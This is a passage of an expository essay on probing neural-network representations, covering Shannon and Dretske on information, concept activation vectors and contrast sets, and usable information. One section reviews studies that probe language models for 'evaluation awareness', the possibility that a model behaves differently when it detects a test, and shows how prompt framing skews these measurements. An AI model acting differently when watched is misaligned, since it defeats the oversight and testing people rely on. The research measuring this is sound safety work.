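Shannon also distinguishes the channel from the source that feeds it. The teletype can transmit at most five bits per symbol, and whether it reaches that rate depends on the source. He models a source as a random process that produces symbols. In one of his examples, a source picks each of five letters with probability 0.2. In another, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. By the entropy formula, the first source produces 2.32 bits per letter and the second 2.12, although the alphabet is the same. In a probing study,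 the labelled inputs correspond to the source and the network to the channel, so a measurement in bits depends on both.

### Dretske on what a signal tells someone

Shannon's quantities are averages over everything a source might send. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske developed an account of what information a single signal carries, and not only how much. Dretske remarks in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) that one can average the amounts of information in two messages, but there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

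His definition has two parts. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, with a threshold of, say, 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both. Second, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, as a photocopy of a photocopy still shows the original. With two links at 0.91, the probability of A given C could fall below 0.9, so C would not carry the information that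 A even though each link met the threshold. Third, receiving the information that something is so should be enough to know it. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody who draws a ball without looking knows that it is red.

This standard is much stricter than requiring a positive number of bits. In the population with 5% cats, R removes 0.616 of the 0.811 bits of uncertainty about "dog". But an animate picture shows a dog with probability only 5/6, so in Dretske's sense R never carries the information that the picture shows a dog. If there were no cats, R would carry that information for every animate picture.

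Background knowledge can have the same effect as removing the cats. In Dretske's chess example, a player learns from a signal that the opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that the opponent's other pieces fill all but one of the other squares the knight could have moved to, the signal also carries the information that the knight is on the remaining square. To a player without that knowledge, it carries only the information that the knight is not on the first square.

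Dretske argues that communication theory only works against a background of fixed conditions, which he calls channel conditions. If every conceivable possibility counted, almost no signal would carry any information, because the spring in a measuring instrument could weaken, the resistance of its wires could change, or a prankster or a god could interfere. The possibility that the spring suddenly behaves like putty gets probability zero. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty, which nobody could do if dust, molecules and radiation counted as things inside it.

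Possibilities of this kind are irrelevant alternatives. A relevant alternative, however unlikely, can prevent a signal from carrying information. Suppose someone sees Jimmy come through the door, and Jimmy has a twin, Johnny, who rarely comes home this early. On Dretske's account, as long as Johnny is a relevant possibility, what the person sees doesn't carry the information that it is Jimmy. If Johnny stops being relevant, the same sight does carry it. On Shannon's measure, by contrast, the rare twin only slightly reduces the number of bits.

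He concedes that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what may count as fixed, but he doesn't regard this as an objection because he finds the same element in the ordinary concept of knowledge. He also holds that information is objective: it exists in gauges and on printed pages whether or not anyone can extract it. The two claims are compatible because, once the alternatives and the background are fixed, whether a signal excludes the alternatives is a matter of fact. What the alternatives and the background should be, and who is entitled to fix them, is a separate question.

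### An objection from closure

Dretske also rejected a principle that most people find obvious, that someone who knows one thing and knows that it entails a second also knows the second. Philosophers call this the closure of knowledge under known entailment. In the standard example, a zoo visitor sees a zebra and knows that it is a zebra, which entails that it isn't a cleverly painted mule. Dretske held that the visitor needn't know that it isn't a painted mule, because a painted mule would look the same.

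In *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, Jäger (2004) argues that Dretske's own definition rules this out. Let e stand for "this is a zebra" and h for "this is a painted mule".

1. Suppose the visitor's view r of the animal carries the information that e. Then P(e | r, k) = 1.
2. Since e entails not-h, not-h is at least as probable as e. So P(not-h | r, k) = 1.
3. Dretske grants the sceptic that people aren't entitled to be certain that such hypotheses are false. So P(not-h | k) < 1.
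4. Both parts of the definition are now satisfied for not-h, so r carries the information that the animal isn't a painted mule.

By the same argument, the sight of one's hand carries the information that there is a material world. Dretske denies that any signal can do that. Jäger then extends the argument to knowledge. If the visitor infers that the animal isn't a painted mule from the fact that it is a zebra, the belief was caused by a signal carrying the information that it isn't a painted mule, which is what Dretske's theory requires for knowledge. So Dretske has to either give up his answer to the sceptic or revise his definition of information. Jäger reports that Dretske agreed that the arguments were on target but hoped to repair the theory.

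The third step looks the most open to question. In his summary of the book, Dretske says that irrelevant alternatives get probability zero. If the painted mule is irrelevant, then P(not-h | k) is already 1 before the visitor looks, so the second part of the definition fails and the view of the animal carries no information that it isn't a mule. The view still carries the information that the animal is a zebra, and Dretske wanted both results. But the view then does nothing to exclude the mule. Dretske also can't grant the sceptic that the mule has some small probability. A painted mule would look the same, so P(e | r, k) would fall below 1 and the visitor wouldn't have the information that the animal is a zebra either.

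The same thing happens in a probing study without cats. R has 1 bit about whether a picture shows a dog or a car. Being a dog entails not being a cat, but R has 0 bits about whether the picture shows a cat, because the study has no pictures of cats. Information about a concept doesn't always extend to everything the concept entails, and it doesn't extend to distinctions already settled by the choice of data.

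### Four bits for a world of 1,600 states

It is easy to list every partition of four kinds of picture. In a richer environment, researchers have to choose which distinctions to measure, as Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) did in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*. They evolved small networks to control an agent on the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid. Blocks fall diagonally towards the agent, one at a time, and it has to catch the small ones (two units wide) and avoid the large ones (four units wide). Its four sensors point upwards, with a two-unit gap between the middle pair, so most readings are ambiguous. The agent has to combine readings from at least two moments to tell how big a block is and where it will land.

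They measured how much the network's internal states M reveal about the environment E beyond what the sensors S show at that moment:

I(E;M|S).

Conditioning on S works like Dretske's background knowledge. It is meant to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose internal states match the scene only because they copy the camera's input.

A block can start in 20 positions, come in two sizes and move in two directions, and it takes 20 steps to fall, so the world has 1,600 possible states. Telling them all apart would take 10.6 bits if they were equally common. Marstaller and colleagues merged them into 16 cells using four binary properties: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right of the agent, whether it is small or large, and whether it is moving left or right. They acknowledge that this encoding "reveals a bias" in what they believe to be important and that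 it underestimates how much there is to discover, but they think it turned out to capture the essential variation.

By the chain rule, the measured information is at most the information about all 1,600 states, because each of the 16 cells merges finer states. If a network kept track of the exact distance to the block, the measure would count only the information about whether the block is to the left or right. The first of the four questions can't add any information when E, M and S refer to the same moment, because the sensors already determine whether a sensor is active.

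The experiment included 200 evolutionary lines of 10,000 generations for each of two designs, an artificial neural network and a network of logic gates. The measure rose on average in both. The logic-gate networks reached higher values and performed better. Of their 200 lines, 18 solved all 80 test cases, while the best neural networks solved 77. The measure correlated with performance across the final logic-gate networks (rank correlation 0.55) but not across the neural networks (−0.10, not statistically significant). When the measure was applied to one question at a time, some nodes mostly contained information about a single feature and others about several.

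The researchers also partitioned the states of the neural networks' hidden nodes, which take continuous values between −1 and 1, by reducing each value to 0 or 1 before computing the measure. Merging values can only lose information, so this step may account for part of the gap between the neural networks and the logic gates. The researchers argue that it can't bias the comparison, because cutting a continuous variable into finer bins adds the same amount to several entropies, and these amounts cancel. However, the cancellation is exact only as the bins become infinitely small, and the experiment used two bins per node.

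### Counting clusters

Shannon faced the same problem with continuous signals. In the last instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, he divides the continuum into a large but finite number of small regions, calculates as if the signal were discrete, and then shrinks the regions. Researchers cannot shrink the regions very far for the activations of a large network, so they also have to choose how many to use.

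Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, made this choice explicit. To compare image networks trained without human labels, they sorted each network's activations for many photographs into K clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. They then fitted a linear probe to predict a photograph's cluster from a list of its concepts, such as objects, scenes, materials and textures, which is the reverse of the usual direction. They used the probe's cross-entropy to estimate the mutual information between the clusters and the concepts.

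The measured information rose steadily with the number of clusters. We would expect this from the inequality for merged labels, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it, because K-means with 1,000 clusters doesn't just split the clusters it finds with 500. If every photograph had its own cluster, the clusters would contain as much information about the concepts as the photographs do. Laina and colleagues therefore fixed K at 1,000 for their main comparison.

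They also report scores that adjust for the number of clusters, but these changed differently as that number grew. On photographs of places, going from 500 to 1,000 clusters moved the normalised information of one network, DeepCluster-v2, from 58.1 to 58.3 out of 100. A version that subtracts the score expected from random groupings fell from 55.6 to 50.9. The share of photographs that the probe put in the right cluster fell from 46% to 40%. The ranking of networks was more stable than any of these scores. It stayed mostly the same between 1,000 and 3,000 clusters, though the network BYOL caught up with the leaders and another, PCL-v2, fell back.

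The concepts also form a partition, and refining it revealed differences that no probe limited to the original labels could have shown. ImageNet, the source of most of the photographs, gives each one a single label out of 1,000. One network had two clusters that both corresponded to the label "French horn", and the probe could not distinguish them using ImageNet labels alone. It could when Laina and colleagues added more object labels, including "person", because the network had separated the photographs by whether they contained people.

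For an early network, MoCo-v1, adding scene labels to the ImageNet labels raised the normalised information from 47.7 to 50.6. For a later network, MoCo-v3, adding scene labels raised the score of 67.7 by only 0.3, and adding texture labels lowered it by 0.4. True mutual information can't fall when labels become finer, so the decrease must come from the fitted probe or the normalisation. Changes of a few tenths of a point on this scale are therefore weak evidence about the network.

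## How the choice of contrast examples changes a measured concept direction

The examples without a concept help to determine the direction that a researcher finds for it. With the difference of means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, their influence is easy to calculate. If the researcher keeps the positive examples but replaces the contrast set, so that its average activation changes from μ⁻ to μ⁻′, the direction changes by

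θ′ − θ = μ⁻ − μ⁻′.

Suppose a network's activation for a picture consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles, and the second is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. Dogs then give (1, 1), cats (1, 0), and cars and lorries (0, 0).

| Contrast set | Average μ⁻ | Direction for "dog" | Cosine with the dog-versus-cat direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
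| Cars | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Cats, cars and lorries, equally common | (1/3, 0) | (2/3, 1) | 0.83 |

The direction found by contrasting dogs with other animals and the one found by contrasting dogs with cars both separate dogs perfectly from their own contrast sets, but only the first isolates what distinguishes dogs from other animals. On the second, a cat scores half as high as a dog.

A linear probe depends on the contrast set in a similar way. Researchers often fit one by logistic regression with a penalty of (λ/2)|w|² on large weights. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

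λw = Σ₊ (1 − qᵢ)hᵢ − Σ₋ qᵢhᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability of the concept that the probe assigns to example i. The first sum runs over the positive examples and the second over the contrast set. If there is no penalty on the offset b, the coefficients in the two sums have the same total, so w points along a difference between two weighted averages. Examples that the probe gets wrong, or nearly wrong, have the largest weights. A cat to which the probe assigns a 60% probability of being a dog counts sixty times as much as a car at 1%.

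### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use random photographs as the contrast set. To find a vector for "striped", they record one layer's activations for photographs of striped things and for the random photographs, then fit a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

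They then use the vector to study the network's predictions. For a photograph x of a zebra, they calculate how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activation moved slightly along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) is the activation, h computes the zebra score from it, and v is the CAV. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means moving the activation towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nearly every photograph, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

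Researchers fit a concept activation vector (CAV) to separate two sets of examples and then use it to move activations. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) treats these as two meanings of a concept direction: the normal of a separating plane and the translation that turns an example into its opposite.

Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, give a CAV. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time, and keep a concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. At one layer, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras. The test checks whether a result depends on which random photographs the researcher drew, but not whether it depends on using random photographs in the first place.

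### Relative vectors

Kim and colleagues also fit relative CAVs, which contrast two named concepts. The contrast set for brown hair might be black hair, and the contrast set for stripes might be dotted and meshed textures together. With differences of means, one can get a relative vector for concepts C and D by subtracting two ordinary vectors that share a random contrast set R:

(μ_C − μ_R) − (μ_D − μ_R) = μ_C − μ_D.

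The random photographs cancel, and so does anything that C and D have in common.

This changes what a TCAV score means. If moving an activation towards stripes raises the zebra score by 3 and moving it towards zigzags raises the score by 2, then moving it along the relative vector from zigzags to stripes raises the score by 1. The relative vector for zigzags is the same vector reversed, so zigzags appear to lower the zebra score even though moving towards them raises it. Ignoring photographs with zero sensitivity, the relative TCAV scores for two concepts add up to 1, so they can't both be high.

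Kim and colleagues used relative scores when they reported that stripes matter for zebras and red for fire engines. The zebra result means that stripes mattered more than the other textures in the comparison. A relative score is a good way to make that comparison, as long as readers know what the alternatives were.

### Drawing a new random sample

Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, measured how much the random sample matters. They fitted a vector for "tail" in the image network VGG16 with 50 random seeds and used each vector to retrieve pictures of cats. The share of cat pictures retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%, with a mean of 52%. Their contrast examples were arrays of random numbers, so the range could differ for random photographs. A modified method, which pushes the two sets of activations apart and averages several fits, narrowed the range to 62%–90%.

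Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly this instability shrinks as the number of random examples, N, grows. The variance of an average over N random examples is proportional to 1/N, so the variance of a difference of means shrinks at the same rate. They prove that this rate also holds for CAVs from logistic regression under mild conditions. Ten times as many random examples therefore reduce the typical deviation by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Experiments on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, with 10 to 300 random examples, agreed with the theory.

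TCAV scores often don't stabilize in the same way. Each photograph contributes only the sign of its sensitivity, and if the sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random examples among several fits and averaging the scores. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept and also finds that results vary less as the number of random sets increases.

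The measured direction also depends on the method used to compute it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tests this on two clouds of points whose means differ along only one axis. The normal of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, changed with the noise level and the random seed, while a direction estimated from how the points vary with the label stayed aligned with the axis.

More random examples bring a vector closer to a limit, but the limit depends on where the examples come from. In the dog example, using a million pictures of cars as the contrast gives the direction (1, 1), and using a million pictures of cats gives (0, 1).

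### Changing the kind of contrast

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained an image network to detect melanoma and fitted CAVs for clinical features of skin lesions, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. An expert had labelled each feature as regular, irregular or absent. The researchers varied the contrast set, using either random images or images in which the feature was absent.

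The classifiers' accuracy was only 50% to 65% with random images and rose to between 60% and 75% with "absent" images. But with "absent" images, the vectors for concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a positive cosine (0.11) with the vector for irregular ones and a zero or negative cosine with the vectors for all other concepts. This pattern disappeared with random images.

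Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared contrast set is responsible, and a small example shows how it could be. Suppose the first number in an activation is 2 when vascular structures are present and 0 when they are absent. The second is 1 for regular structures, −1 for irregular ones and 0 if there are none. Contrasting each type with the absent case gives the directions (2, 1) for regular structures and (2, −1) for irregular ones. Their cosine similarity is 0.6 because both mostly encode the presence of vascular structures. Contrasting regular with irregular structures directly gives (0, 2), which encodes only regularity.

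The TCAV scores were similar with both contrast sets, and irregular features generally had high scores for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. But Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical vectors can produce meaningful scores, because one set had poor accuracy and the other did not seem to represent the intended concepts. Plausible scores that stay similar when the contrast set changes are therefore not enough to show that a vector matches its label.

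Even when contrast examples are chosen at random, their content affects the concept vector. In a synthetic dataset where each object has one colour, Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for red pointed partly away from those for blue and green. Random images contain blue and green objects, so a red-versus-random vector also encodes "not blue" and "not green".

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, replaced the whole dataset. They fitted vectors for 32 concepts in a network that classifies scenes, once with photographs from ADE20k and once with photographs from Pascal. Both versions usually worked well on their own data, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance. Yet the average cosine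 between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08, with 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

The positive examples changed too, so the contrast examples alone may not explain this difference. The low cosines show that high accuracy on one dataset doesn't determine a single direction for the concept. A vector from one dataset might still work on the other, because different vectors can classify similarly when parts of the activation are correlated.

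With text, researchers also have to decide whether the contrast examples should lack the concept or express its opposite. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) mostly uses sentences that are close in meaning but lack the concept. For some concepts it uses passages that express the opposite pole, and it acknowledges that these still express the concept. A vector for ambition fitted against contentment would resemble the regular-versus-irregular vector, whereas one fitted against unrelated text would also encode whether the topic comes up.

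### Thirty-six ways to measure evaluation awareness

Researchers who worry that a language model might behave differently during tests have looked for "evaluation awareness" in its activations. They usually subtract the mean activations on prompts that read like ordinary use ("deployment") from the mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation. They use the resulting direction to score each model, then compare scores across models. Two such studies reported opposite trends with model size.

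Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much these scores depend on the wording of the prompts. Noël wrote six prompts that frame a task as an evaluation and six that frame it as deployment, all wrapped around identical task text. Pairing every evaluation framing with every deployment framing gave 36 directions per model.

Noël scored directions on 400 separate items labelled as testing or deployment, using the highest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across layers. A score of 0.2 means that the AUROC at the highest-scoring layer was 0.7 or 0.3. The formula discards the sign, so a direction that ranks deployment items above testing items can get the same score as one that ranks them correctly.

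The main comparison used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows three of the 36 pairs. All three use the same evaluation framing, in which human supervisors are watching a monitored trial. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
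| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude from the first framing that larger models are more aware of being tested, and from the third that they are less aware. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

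Four models are very few for a correlation, and noise alone could also produce both signs. For every evaluation framing, Noël found deployment framings that gave opposite signs, but calculated that noise symmetric around zero would do this 83% of the time. Better evidence comes from splitting the test items in half and fitting the slopes separately on each half. The 36 slopes from one half correlated at 0.78 with those from the other, or 0.87 after a standard correction for halving the number of items. So most of the variation between framings is not noise from the choice of items. But both halves use the same four models, so this doesn't show that a framing's slope would persist in other Qwen2.5 models, let alone in models generally.

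Noël also ran the design on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, up to 32 billion parameters. The correlations again had both signs, ranging from −0.62 to +0.999 for Qwen3 and from −0.84 to +0.995 for OLMo-2. But the signs were less evenly balanced, with 67% of pairs giving a positive correlation for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2.

### Why more prompts help and more test items do not

To analyse these scores, Noël uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues presented in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. It deals with measurements that depend on the examiner's choices. A pupil's essay mark, for example, depends on the pupil, the grader and the essay topic. The pupil is the object of measurement, and the grader and topic are called facets. The theory estimates how much of the variance in marks comes from each of the three and from their interactions.

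Here the model m is the object, and the facets are the framing pair w and the sample of test items i. One can write a score as

X = μ + m + w + i + mw + mi + wi + residual.

The term m is the part of a model's score that stays the same under all framings and items. The term w raises or lowers every model's score equally, so it can't change their order. The interaction mw can change the order because it is how much a framing favours one model over another. In the table above, for example, the smallest model scores higher than the largest in a private chat but lower in an agent's job.

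In the Qwen2.5 experiment, differences between models that persisted across framings and items accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. When Noël averaged over all framings, the highest and lowest of the four models' scores were 0.023 apart, compared with 0.102 for the same models' published scores.

How reliably can such scores rank models? For k framing pairs and n samples of items, the generalizability coefficient is

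Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)),

where each σ² is the variance of one term. A coefficient of 1 would mean that differences between the models' average scores reflect only the models, and a common minimum is 0.80. More test items reduce the last two terms in the denominator but leave σ²_mw/k as it was.

Suppose the interaction between model and framing has a variance of 13, and each of the other three terms has a variance of 1. With one framing pair and one item sample, Eρ² is 1/16, or 0.06. With a hundred item samples and still one framing pair, it is only 0.07. With twenty framing pairs and one item sample it is 0.37, and with twenty of each it is 0.59.

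In Noël's data, the interaction with framings was 13.4 times as large as the interaction with items. The coefficient for one framing pair and one item sample was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to at most 0.021, while unlimited framings with a fixed number of item samples would raise it to 0.541. On these estimates, reaching 0.80 would require more items as well as more framings. Noël's more practical recommendation of about nine framing pairs assumes that models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

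The 36 pairs also provide less evidence than 36 independently written pairs would, because they reuse twelve framings. The coefficient for the full design is 0.629 when the analysis treats the pairs as independent and 0.257 when it accounts for the crossing.

These figures come from one preprint by a single author, and the most detailed ones rest on four small models. In OLMo-2, the model accounted for 13.1% of the variance, and the coefficient for a single pair was 0.263. Both are low, but they are more than ten times the Qwen2.5 figures under the same calculation. The size of the framing effect also depends on which framings Noël wrote. Noël answers that both published correlations fall within the range of the 36 pairs, so the set isn't more varied than current practice. This defence is weak because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 would contain almost any correlation.

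Noël presents the result as a claim about the estimator and leaves open whether models represent that they are being evaluated. A model could have a stable internal sign of evaluation even if the difference between two prompts measures that sign badly.

### What the directions have in common

Noël compared the directions themselves in ten models from four families. Two directions from the same framing pair, computed on separate halves of the task texts, had an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. The direction hardly depends on which tasks the researcher uses but depends heavily on the framing.

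Write eᵢ for the average activation under evaluation framing i and pⱼ for the average under deployment framing j. With ē and p̄ as the averages over framings, every direction consists of three parts:

eᵢ − pⱼ = (ē − p̄) + (eᵢ − ē) − (pⱼ − p̄).

Noël estimates that 27.3% of the direction variance is common to all pairs, 39.9% is specific to the evaluation framing, and 31.5% is specific to the deployment framing.

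Given these shares, two directions with no framing in common have an expected cosine of about 0.27. The expected cosine is 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67 if they share the evaluation framing and 0.59 if they share the deployment framing. Each of the 36 directions shares its evaluation framing with five others, its deployment framing with another five, and neither with the remaining 25, which gives the average of 0.375. The 0.27 figure is more relevant for two research groups that write all their prompts independently.

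Even 0.27 is good evidence that the directions have something in common, because two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.03. Averaging directions from several framings can also bring out the common part, because the parts specific to each framing partly cancel. If new framings resemble Noël's, a direction from one pair has an expected cosine of about 0.53 with the common part, and a direction averaged over six framings of each kind reaches about 0.83. The strongest case for a shared concept is that the effect of wording is an error researchers can average away.

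Averaging over framings removes what is peculiar to each one and keeps what they all share. The shared part contains everything that distinguishes the average evaluation framing from the average deployment framing, whether or not the researcher intended to include it. That may include a representation of being tested, but it may also include the vocabulary of supervision and scoring, or the fact that deployment prompts mention users.

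### Choosing and reporting contrast sets

Researchers should choose contrast examples that fit the claim they are testing. Random photographs, for example, may contain too few cats to support a claim that a network distinguishes dogs from cats. For a claim about evaluation in general, a single wording each for evaluation and deployment is too narrow. Researchers can write several framings of each and pair every evaluation framing with every deployment framing, which shows how much each side contributes to the measured direction.

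The number of prompts in a study is a poor guide to how many contrasts it tried. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from one set of 16 prompt pairs and tests it on four other datasets. The separate test data guard against memorising the prompts, but every score depends on that one set of pairs. How much 16 pairs add over one depends on how they vary. In Noël's design, where only the task changes within a framing, a single task gives almost the same direction as the full set (cosine 0.99). With contrast examples from an earlier study, which vary in surface form, the direction from a single example has a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction from the full set.

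The positive and contrast examples should also match in surface form, so that length, topic or format can't separate them. *CG-Probes* (2026), which looks for directions in embeddings of patients' queries, pairs each baseline text with a higher-grade variant on the same topic and averages the differences. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

(1/N) Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ) = ā − b̄.

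Pairing therefore changes nothing in the calculation itself. It helps because it forces the researcher to include each topic equally often on both sides.

Matching controls only for features the researcher thought of, so it helps to check how well surface features alone predict the labels. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fits probes to predict how a model resolves conflicting instructions. A classifier that sees only a description of the conflict, such as the type of constraint, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The best activation probe reaches 0.97, which is 47 percentage points above chance but only 17 above that classifier.

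The data used to score a direction need the same check as the data used to fit it. Noël's fitting prompts contained identical tasks, but in the 400 items used for scoring, the testing items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment items were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction that tracks format could score well without containing any information about evaluation.

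A study should report the result for each contrast set, because an average can hide a change of sign between sets. A stricter test is to fit a direction on one contrast set and score it on examples from another. For example, testing how well a direction fitted to separate dogs from cars also separates dogs from cats shows how much of it is specific to dogs rather than common to animals.

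## Information that a limited reader can extract

After settling on labels and examples, a researcher still has to choose a probe family. Mutual information requires no such choice because it puts no limit on computation. An encoder that replaces every sentence with a random serial number therefore has as much mutual information with grammar as a trained network does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an analyst who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information for a reader who can use only a stated set of prediction methods.

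### Usable information

They call this set the predictive family, V. In probing, V is the probe family. Each member f takes an activation r, or nothing at all (written ∅), and returns probabilities for the labels. The reader's remaining uncertainty, or V-entropy, is the lowest cross-entropy that members of V can reach or come arbitrarily close to:

H_V(T|R) = inf E[−log₂ f[r](t)], over all f in V.

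H_V(T) is the same quantity with ∅ in place of r. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R).

The family V has to allow the reader to ignore the activation. If a member of V can return a given set of probabilities for some input, V must also contain a member that returns those probabilities for every input. This condition ensures that usable information can't be negative. Linear probes meet it because setting all the weights to zero leaves only the offset.

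Its relation to mutual information follows from the fact that cross-entropy is the true uncertainty plus a divergence. If V includes the true base rates of the labels, H_V(T) equals H(T), and

I_V(R→T) = I(T;R) − (the smallest average divergence from the true probabilities within V).

An unrestricted V contains the true probabilities, so the divergence is zero and usable information equals mutual information. A smaller V may contain nothing close to them, which leaves the divergence above zero.

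### A bit that linear probes cannot extract

Suppose the label t and a key k are independent fair bits, and the activation is R = (k, t XOR k), where XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. This is a simple cipher in which t XOR k is the encrypted label.

| k | t XOR k | t | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
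| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The activation determines t, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. A linear probe computes a score z = w₁k + w₂(t XOR k) + b and converts it into a probability σ(z) that t = 1. In the two rows with t = 0, the scores are b and b + w₁ + w₂. In the two rows with t = 1, they are b + w₂ and b + w₁. Both pairs have the same average, m.

The penalty for each row is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. As a function of z, this penalty is convex, so the average penalty within each pair is at least the penalty at m. The cross-entropy is therefore at least

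½[−log₂ σ(−m)] + ½[−log₂ σ(m)] ≥ 1 bit,

and the probe reaches 1 bit by giving every row a probability of one half. Linear probes extract 0 bits. The difference of means also fails, because both labels have the average activation (½, ½).

A probe with a hidden layer can extract the whole bit using two hidden units. Unit A adds the two numbers. Unit B adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. As the table shows, A − 2B equals t in every row. The probe can bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up this output.

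A probe can extract zero bits of usable information and still classify more accurately than chance. A line that separates the first row from the other three classifies 75% of cases correctly, but a linear probe can't turn that line into probabilities with a cross-entropy below 1 bit.

If the network's next layer computes t and stores it as a separate number, the linearly usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information, so usable information is suitable for measuring what a network's computation achieves. Xu and colleagues make the same point about decryption, which adds no mutual information but makes a message far more useful to its reader.

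Usable information also depends on which variable is predicted from which. In this example, R has four equally likely values, so its uncertainty is 2 bits, and knowing t rules out two of those values. A linear probe with four outputs can learn this, so I_V(T→R) is 1 bit even though I_V(R→T) is 0. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions in cryptography, which are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

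### What an activation adds to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, apply this measure to a common practice in probing. Researchers often fit one probe to the activation R and another to a baseline B, such as a fixed vector for the word, and subtract the scores. Measured by cross-entropy, the result estimates

I_V(R→T) − I_V(B→T).

Subtracting the baseline's score penalizes an activation for lacking information that the baseline has. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, a blog post on the same work, Hewitt gives an example sentence in which "record" appears once as a noun and once as a verb. A probe that sees only each word's fixed vector assigns the same part of speech to both and labels 75% of the words correctly. A hypothetical activation encodes a word's part of speech only where it differs from the word's usual one. A probe on that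 activation labels 25% correctly, so the subtraction gives −50 points, even though the activation supplies exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

Conditional probing instead gives the second probe both inputs. The researcher fits one probe to the baseline alone and one to the baseline and activation together, and takes the difference:

I_V(R→T|B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R).

In the example, this gives 100% − 75% = 25 points. With unlimited probes and a baseline computed from the activation, the two methods agree, because the activation already contains everything in the baseline. With limited probes, the conditional figure can be higher, since a deeper layer may preserve a word's identity in a form the probe can't read. The conditional figure can't be lower, because a probe with both inputs can ignore the baseline.

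Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to test five properties of English text: coarse and fine parts of speech, dependency labels, named entities (names of people, places and so on) and sentiment. The table shows their results, in bits, for ELMo, a language model with three layers. One layer holds fixed word vectors and served as the baseline, while the other two take context into account.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
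|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
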